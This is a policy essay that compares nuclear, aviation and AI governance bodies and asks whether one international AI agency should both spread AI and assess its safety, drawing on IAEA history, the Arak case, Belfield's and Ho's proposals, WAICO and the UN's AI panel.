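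Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) studied civilian nuclear help that governments gave each other directly, using more than 2,000 cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Short case studies of India and Pakistan support the statistics. Fuhrmann concludes that even training scientists or supplying research reactors raises the risk of proliferation, and that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

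One objection to both studies is that governments choose what to ask for. Suppose that 10 out of 100 countries secretly want a bomb, and that 80 per cent of those ask for fuel-cycle help, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. If everyone who asks gets help, eight of the 44 recipients (18 per cent) will want a bomb, compared with two of the 56 other countries (4 per cent). Recipients would then be about five times as likely to seek weapons even if the help had no effect. Researchers can adjust for visible differences between countries, such as hostile neighbours, but adjusting for a secret intention is much harder.

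Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often "subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's ability to build weapons, contrary to the assumption that such help always adds to it. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that a nuclear power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also creates political obstacles. A country with such a programme buys from foreign companies, has large visible sites and is usually inspected, so other governments are more likely to detect secret weapons work. It also has more to lose from sanctions.

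Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Among countries that already had a weapons programme, those with nuclear power were not significantly more likely to succeed. However, few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons, so any study of this kind could miss a real effect.

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest because they measure different things. Miller counted countries that were running or building nuclear power reactors, Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements, and Brown and Kaplow examined Agency projects. Help with enrichment could raise the risk of weapons even if ordinary power stations do not.

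None of these studies measured reactor safety, and their results don't easily apply to it. A government may want a bomb and hide its work from inspectors, but every government wants to avoid a meltdown, so assistance that teaches people to handle nuclear material could increase the risk of weapons while reducing the risk of accidents. A comparable study of safety would test whether countries that received help then fixed known problems faster than similar countries that asked for help and didn't receive it.

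Miller attributes the political obstacles largely to governments that worried about weapons and acted to stop their spread. Assistance for power reactors may carry fairly little proliferation risk because it comes with inspections and the threat of sanctions. His explanation is a warning for safety, however, because a government that accepts help and then neglects its safety regulator faces much less scrutiny.

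### Iran's request for safety help at Arak

In 2006 Iran asked the Agency for help with a research reactor it was building at Arak, under a project titled "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a research Reactor". Arak was a heavy-water reactor, a type whose used fuel is a good source of weapons-grade plutonium. Gregory Schulte, the US ambassador to the Agency, said the reactor could produce enough plutonium for about two weapons a year, according to *Security Council Deadlocks on Iran* (Kerr, 2006). Iran said it needed the reactor for medical isotopes. Canada replied that Arak was unnecessarily large for that purpose but an ideal size for making plutonium.

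Iran defended the request with a strong version of the argument for joining assistance and safety. Its ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, said Iran would build the reactor anyway and that it would be better to have it under safeguards and the Agency's safety department. He also cited a General Conference resolution from that September urging states to seek safety help. The Agency's staff saw no legal obstacle. They told member states they were certain the project would not advance the activities that worried the Security Council, and left the decision to the Board.

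The opposing argument is that making a reactor safer also makes it more likely to run reliably, and a reliable reactor produces more plutonium. Even if the Agency's advice covered only accident prevention, it could therefore have made Arak more useful to a weapons programme.

Board members disagreed about whether to help Iran with its Arak heavy water reactor. *IAEA board to make decision on Arak heavy water reactor* (2006), from Iran's state news agency IRNA, reported that many members, including Russia and China, supported expert help to bring the reactor up to the Agency's safety standards. Western governments objected. Egypt complained that all the questions about Iran's projects had come from donors, and Bolivia feared that a vote would endanger the entire assistance programme.

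On 23 November the Board approved the programme without a vote, but left out Arak. It accepted seven other Iranian requests, according to Dawn's *IAEA blocks aid for Iran’s reactor* (2006). In *Statement by U.S. Ambassador Gregory Schulte on Removing Arak* (2006), Schulte insisted that the Board had removed the project entirely. But the Board had only approved all requests "with the exception of" Arak, and this wording let both the United States and Iran claim victory, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board denies Iranian request for help in building reactor*. Iran could ask again two years later.

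The refusal meant that Arak did not become an Agency-assisted project, so the safety standards did not become binding on it by that route. Iran's safeguards obligations still applied, as the Agency's lawyers had pointed out. An assistance programme can give leverage to the recipient as well as the Agency. Soltanieh, for example, had warned that a refusal could lead Iran's parliament to limit cooperation with the Agency.

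A month later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1737 (2006)* ordered Iran to stop work on all heavy-water projects. It allowed the Agency to continue some assistance to Iran, including for food, medicine and safety, as long as the work was unrelated to enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water. The Agency's staff then had to sort the 55 projects in which Iran took part or could take part, and the IAEA reported the results in *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007).

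| Projects | Could continue | Activities needed separate approval | Stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | 11 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Regional | 20 | 10 | 4 | 34 |
| Interregional | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 33 | 12 | 10 | 55 |

DW's *IAEA Cuts Aid to Iran* (2007) reported that the Board approved the cuts in March 2007. Six of the 11 national projects that could continue were for safety, including help for Iran's nuclear regulator and a safety evaluation of an existing research reactor in Tehran. Staff stopped a project to prepare the owner of future power plants, even though its stated aim was "safe and reliable" nuclear power.

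This weakens the claim that the Agency can't separate safety assistance from promotion. Its staff did most of the sorting in less than seven weeks and found only 12 projects too mixed to approve or stop as a whole. Some of their labels were generous, though. They classed a project at the Bushehr power station as safety work, although it also helped the owner commission and start up the plant. A pure safety agency would face the same difficulty, because a new operator can't run a reactor safely until it has learned how to run one.

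The Arak reactor never operated, so what happened there can't show whether refusing safety help was a mistake. Iran removed the reactor's core in January 2016 under an agreement with six world powers, and Israel bombed the site in June 2025.

### Aviation's joint mandates

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, also combines development with safety. Its 1944 founding treaty directs it to encourage the growth of international air travel and to promote flight safety. Fischer considers its safety functions comparable to the IAEA's but points out that they are not tied to a single form of energy. The two agencies are more alike than this suggests, since ICAO depends on a single form of transport.

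ICAO has more influence over national safety rules than the IAEA does. Governments must tell it where their rules differ from its standards, and since 1999 it has audited how well they oversee aviation safety. A joint mandate therefore doesn't prevent an international body from checking its members' work, but the mandate doesn't explain ICAO's checks. A country with poor aviation oversight can lose access to foreign airports, because other governments may refuse to recognise its certificates. A nuclear plant doesn't need that kind of foreign recognition to operate.

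ICAO's experience also does not show that a promoter will be candid about uncertain harm. Investigators can usually count the people killed in an air crash within days, and airlines know their names, so ICAO seldom has to estimate deaths that nobody can detect. The IAEA's public statements about Chernobyl were most clearly wrong in their estimates of such deaths.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a closer parallel to the old US Atomic Energy Commission, whose two roles Congress separated in 1974, because the FAA also had a legal duty to promote the industry it regulated. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The US transport secretary, Federico Peña, quickly assured the public that the airline was safe, but the FAA grounded it the following month. That October, Congress made safety the FAA's highest priority and removed its duty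 to promote civil aviation, but left a weaker duty to encourage the industry's development.

The change shows that American legislators came to see the joint mandate as a problem, or at least as an embarrassment after a crash. It is poor evidence that removing a promotional duty makes a regulator independent, because a regulator can stay close to an industry whose expertise it relies on, whatever its legal mandate. The FAA later let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

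### When operators check each other

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is a better test of whether fear of a shared disaster improves safety. Companies that run nuclear plants founded it in 1989, after Chernobyl, and they send teams to review one another's plants. The companies have a commercial interest in nuclear power and no duty to write public standards. They pay for these reviews, which is good evidence that they worry about accidents at other companies' plants.

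It is harder to tell how many accidents the reviews prevent. The owner of Fukushima Daiichi was a member in 2011, but membership did not protect the plant from the tsunami. One failure can't show that the reviews are useless, since they may have averted accidents elsewhere. After Fukushima, the members agreed to review plants more often.

WANO keeps its review reports confidential. This may help engineers speak frankly about mistakes, but it prevents the public from checking whether a plant has corrected them. Fear of accidents had already led operators to inspect one another's plants through their own association, so an international safety body doesn't need to promote nuclear power to benefit from that fear.

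## Should an international AI body both spread the technology and judge its safety?

An international body could offer countries access to advanced AI if they accept safety rules. But the people who estimate how much harm AI does should work for a different organisation, with its own money and its own right to publish. A treaty can make access depend on safety without putting one director in charge of both. People who propose an AI body modelled on the IAEA tend to miss this, partly because they confuse the IAEA's weapons inspections with its safety work.

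### What an "IAEA for AI" would do

The phrase "IAEA for AI" can refer to inspection, safety standards or the sharing of benefits. Inspectors would check whether anyone was secretly training a dangerous model, much as IAEA safeguards inspectors look for diverted uranium. Standards would set out how developers should test a model and protect it from theft. Sharing benefits would mean giving poorer countries models, computing power and training. Most proposals combine all three, according to *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024).

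The idea spread in 2023, when Guterres and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both backed it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a detailed version that copies Article II of the IAEA's Statute. The new agency would "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of frontier AI models to peace, health and prosperity". It would also ensure, as far as it could, that nobody developed or deployed these models, the most advanced of their time, unsafely or insecurely.

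Belfield's version improves on Article II of the IAEA Statute in one respect, by making safety one of the agency's objectives. Article II pairs promotion with a bar on military use and doesn't cover safety. But Belfield's version, like the Statute, has no rule about which objective comes first when they conflict.

The IAEA sends reactor safety reviewers only when invited, although Belfield writes that it "monitors the safety and security of facilities like nuclear power plants". An AI agency with compulsory safety inspections would therefore have a power that governments have refused to give the IAEA.

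### Does access win participation?

Belfield would combine the tasks mainly because countries would join to get advanced chips. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of them. Many steps in the chip supply chain depend on only one to three companies, while each dual-use good that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Under Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", a country could import the best chips only if the agency had certified its AI regulation.

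The agency could do some of its monitoring remotely. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

The IAEA's history supports part of this argument, since its assistance attracted members. But access to chips would motivate some countries more than others. China, which has faced American export controls, might make large concessions to get them. The United States controls much of the supply, so it would be offering the incentive to others.

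Wasil's doubts are about enforcement. The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council but can't punish it. When the chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, found Syria in violation in 2021, it suspended some of Syria's privileges, but Russia's support for Syria in the Security Council blocked stronger action. These cases show how much an inspectorate depends on the great powers, but they aren't an argument against a dual mandate in particular, because an agency with no promotional role would have the same problem.

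*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to use access as an incentive without a dual mandate, by dividing the work among four possible institutions.

| Institution | Main work | Existing models |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on opportunities and risks | The UN's climate panel |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | ICAO, the IAEA |
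| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and give countries access | Gavi, which supplies vaccines; the IAEA's present-day reserve of reactor fuel |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out technical safety research on a large scale | The physics laboratory CERN |

The IAEA appears twice because Ho and colleagues assign its standards and its fuel supply to different institutions. They consider merging some institutions, and call the Commission and the Safety Project an "obvious pairing". But they suggest only linking the institutions that handle access and rules, so that a country would have to take part in the governance regime to get AI from the Collaborative. This weakens Belfield's case for a single agency, because the incentive works just as well when one body sets the condition and another supplies the technology.

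The proposal in "International Institutions for Advanced AI" is untested, and the paper doesn't claim that its grouping of functions is the best one. Five of its eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one of them as a contractor. Such companies would sell to the Collaborative, while the Governance Organization would judge their products.

Harry Law and Lewis Ho's *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (2023) cites both studies that linked some nuclear assistance to weapons programmes. The same worry applies to AI, perhaps more strongly. A model that helps a chemist find new medicines may also help someone make a poison, and Ho and colleagues doubt that the Collaborative could spread powerful general-purpose systems without spreading dangerous ones.

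### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and traces of either can reveal secret work. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that AI requires no comparable material that inspectors could trace, because it is essentially software, with uses throughout society. They prefer an international agency modelled on the UN's climate panel, or an expanded role for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which regularly revises its technical rules.

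Belfield replies that training a frontier model requires huge data centres, which inspectors could find. He is right about training, but the finished model is a file that people can copy. He also accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly, because developers would then need fewer chips.

Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching the performance of a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1 million in four years. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink like that. Inspectors watching only the largest data centres would eventually miss the smaller training runs.

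The ability to copy a model also weakens the bargain over access. The IAEA can in principle take back what it supplied. An AI agency could cut off a service that it hosted on its own computers or stop further deliveries of chips, but it could never be sure of recovering a model that a country had downloaded.

Countries may also get the technology elsewhere, as buyers of reactors did in the IAEA's early years. Several Chinese companies now release capable models that anyone can download and run. A government that can use one of these for free has less reason to admit inspectors in exchange for another model, though it may still need chips.

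Because companies control the technology, an AI agency that both spread it and judged its safety would have a more specific conflict of interest than the IAEA has. In the 1950s governments held the uranium and much of the expertise. An AI agency that wanted to share the best models would probably have to buy access from the few companies that make them. Suppose it had negotiated a cheap service from one company for 40 poor countries, and its testers then found that the model gave useful help to people attacking water systems. If the agency issued a public warning, it could lose its discount and those countries could lose the service.

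The industry doesn't need an international agency to create demand either. Guterres said in his speech *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* that AI had reached a billion people in two years, and that private investment in its infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the previous year. Poorer countries have a good case for help with access, but an agency can provide that help without campaigning for everyone to use more AI.

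Finally, safety research and capability research overlap. Training a model to follow instructions reliably can prevent accidents, but it also makes the product easier to sell. Testing whether a model can break into computer networks measures a skill that both defenders and criminals want. Ho and colleagues add that safety researchers may do their best work close to the developers, and that some safety researchers need access to a model's inner workings, which they could leak or copy.

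It would therefore be much harder to sort AI research into safety and promotion than it was for the IAEA's staff to sort Iran's assistance projects in 2007. Estimating harm is easier to separate from promotion, because an evaluator can understand a model well without a stake in how many people use it.

### AI bodies that already mix the tasks

The European Union's AI Office resembles the IAEA in structure but has far more legal power. It is part of the European Commission, which set it up in 2024, and it enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 1 says the law is meant to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Office opened with separate units for safety, regulation and innovation.

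The Act offers some protection against a bias toward promotion. Companies can challenge fines in court, and independent scientists can formally alert the Office to a model that may pose a serious risk. But the Commission chooses those scientists, and the Office decides what to do about their alerts. Court challenges mostly help companies that think the Office has been too strict, and offer little to people who think it has been too lenient.

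Belfield hoped that an international agency would grow out of cooperation among national AI safety institutes. Within nine months of his paper, two of the most important institutes had new names and priorities. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In the same announcement, the government presented an agreement with the AI company Anthropic on using AI in public services.

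The British institute studies risks and doesn't sell AI, but it was part of a department that also wanted the industry to grow. The change of focus shows how a government can influence an assessor by deciding which harms it studies, without altering its results. The choice was defensible, since a small team can't study everything.

The US government went further in June 2025, when it turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre still tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but its tasks also include representing American interests abroad and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". If it published a serious flaw in an American model, a foreign regulator could use the finding to justify the kind of rule the centre is supposed to oppose. This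 doesn't prove that either institute has softened a finding.

China's AI Safety and Development Association has both tasks in its name. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as the country's counterpart to AI safety institutes abroad. China also proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), the agreement is meant to steer AI's development "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction".

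WAICO's practical priorities are closer to promoting AI than to judging its safety. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists them as building AI capacity in developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN's work. A Council of members will make decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. The organisation had 38 founding members by November, when China became the first country to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

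One of WAICO's functions is to support open-source AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). This could create a conflict of interest. If evidence showed that a freely downloadable model was helping people build weapons, WAICO would have to choose between warning the world and defending a practice it is supposed to encourage. Its host country's leading companies also rely on open-source releases to win users.

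Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), argues that WAICO treats AI safety largely as a matter of distributing capabilities to countries that lack them. She also thinks WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged more rigorous testing of Chinese models, some of which are easier to misuse than comparable Western ones. WAICO has no record to judge yet, and little was known about its funding in August 2026.

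### The UN's panel and the call for a framework

The UN has started to separate the tasks. When Guterres launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, he said the system would rest on "policy, science and capacity", according to the UN's transcript. The Dialogue, which handles policy, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and meets again in New York in 2027. To build capacity, more than 20 governments have nominated centres for a training network, and Guterres was preparing a proposal for a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and computing power.

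A panel of 40 experts provides the science, and it published its first report on 1 July. The experts serve in a personal capacity, and their co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of Ho's, and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's job is to assess AI's effects, so it has more in common with UNSCEAR than with the IAEA.

Guterres still did much of the talking at the Geneva meeting, where he drew three warnings from the science, about the speed of AI, the concentration of power and the loss of truth. Bengio gave a starker warning, telling UN News that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Kawamori, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*).

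Guterres didn't include that sentence, although he warned that some lines "cannot be uncrossed". He also said that AI could become "the great equalizer of the twenty-first century". The UN's own news service published Bengio's warning, and there is no sign that Guterres wanted to hide it. But anyone who heard only the Secretary-General would have got a milder account of the danger.

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Participants also wanted shared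 regional pools of AI chips, so there were demands for safety and access at the same time, as there were for nuclear technology in the 1950s.

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that people trust nuclear energy because "we acted to hold their makers to account", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). National regulators did most of this, not the IAEA, so an AI agency with powers like the IAEA's couldn't hold companies to account without national laws that also held them to account.

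### Four possible designs

Governments could have one body both spread AI and judge its safety, divide these jobs between departments, create two bodies, or add a separate assessor of harm. The table shows how each option would probably work.

| Design | Who chooses the questions | Who pays | Who announces results | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body | Its director and member governments | Governments, through one budget, perhaps with gifts from companies | The director | The early US Atomic Energy Commission |
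| One body with separate departments | The safety department proposes; the director and governments decide | Governments, through one budget that the departments share | The director | The IAEA |
| Two bodies | The safety body's own director and board | Governments, through separate budgets | The safety body's director | The US regulator after 1975 |
| Separate assessor of harm | Its scientists, within a broad remit from governments | Governments, through a fund that promoters and companies don't control | The scientists | UNSCEAR; the UN's AI panel |

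A single body would be the simplest to run, and it could suspend a country's access to the technology as soon as its inspectors found a problem. But one director would both negotiate with AI companies and decide whether to publish bad news about them. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* cautions against an "overly broad global AI agency without a specific mandate", and a dual mandate would make that breadth harder to avoid.

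Separate departments would give the safety staff some independence while letting both groups share what they know, which matters for AI because safety experts are scarce. But the director would still divide the money and approve the press releases, and the 2005 announcement on Chernobyl went wrong at the press release stage.

With two bodies, the safety director would answer to a separate board and wouldn't need to protect the access programme. Countries might be slower to join a body that only set rules, so linking it to the supply of chips or models would be useful. But if a country could lose its chips by failing a safety review, its government would press hard for a pass. The safety body would need to publish the reasons for its decisions so that outsiders could see when it had given in.

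A separate assessor, which could be added to any of the other designs, would estimate how many people AI harms and how badly. It would not inspect data centres or write rules. Its estimates would matter most when the harm is hard to see. A chatbot that seriously harmed one user in 100,000 would harm 10,000 people if it had a billion users. A trial with 1,000 people would miss the problem about 99 times out of 100, and the company could truthfully say that it had found no harm.

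The assessor would need better protection than the WHO had on radiation. It should not have to consult the promoters before planning a study, as the WHO must under its 1959 agreement with the IAEA, and it should employ enough specialists to check other people's work. It would also need accident records and access to unreleased models, which only companies can provide. An international panel can't compel companies to provide these, so their home countries would have to require it by law.

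An AI assessor would also have to work faster than UNSCEAR, which can spend years on a review because the nature of the radiation from an old accident doesn't change. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated. The assessor would therefore have to issue quick warnings between its main reports and publicly correct any that turned out to be wrong.

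Of the four, the separate assessor is the best place to start. It requires no agreement on inspections or chip exports, and the UN already has a panel that could grow into the role. Two bodies would make sense later, if governments agreed to binding safety rules and needed someone to enforce them. Until then, governments could let the panel choose some of its own questions, guarantee its budget for several years, and have Bengio and Ressa present its findings without the Secretary-General, who appeared beside them at the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).
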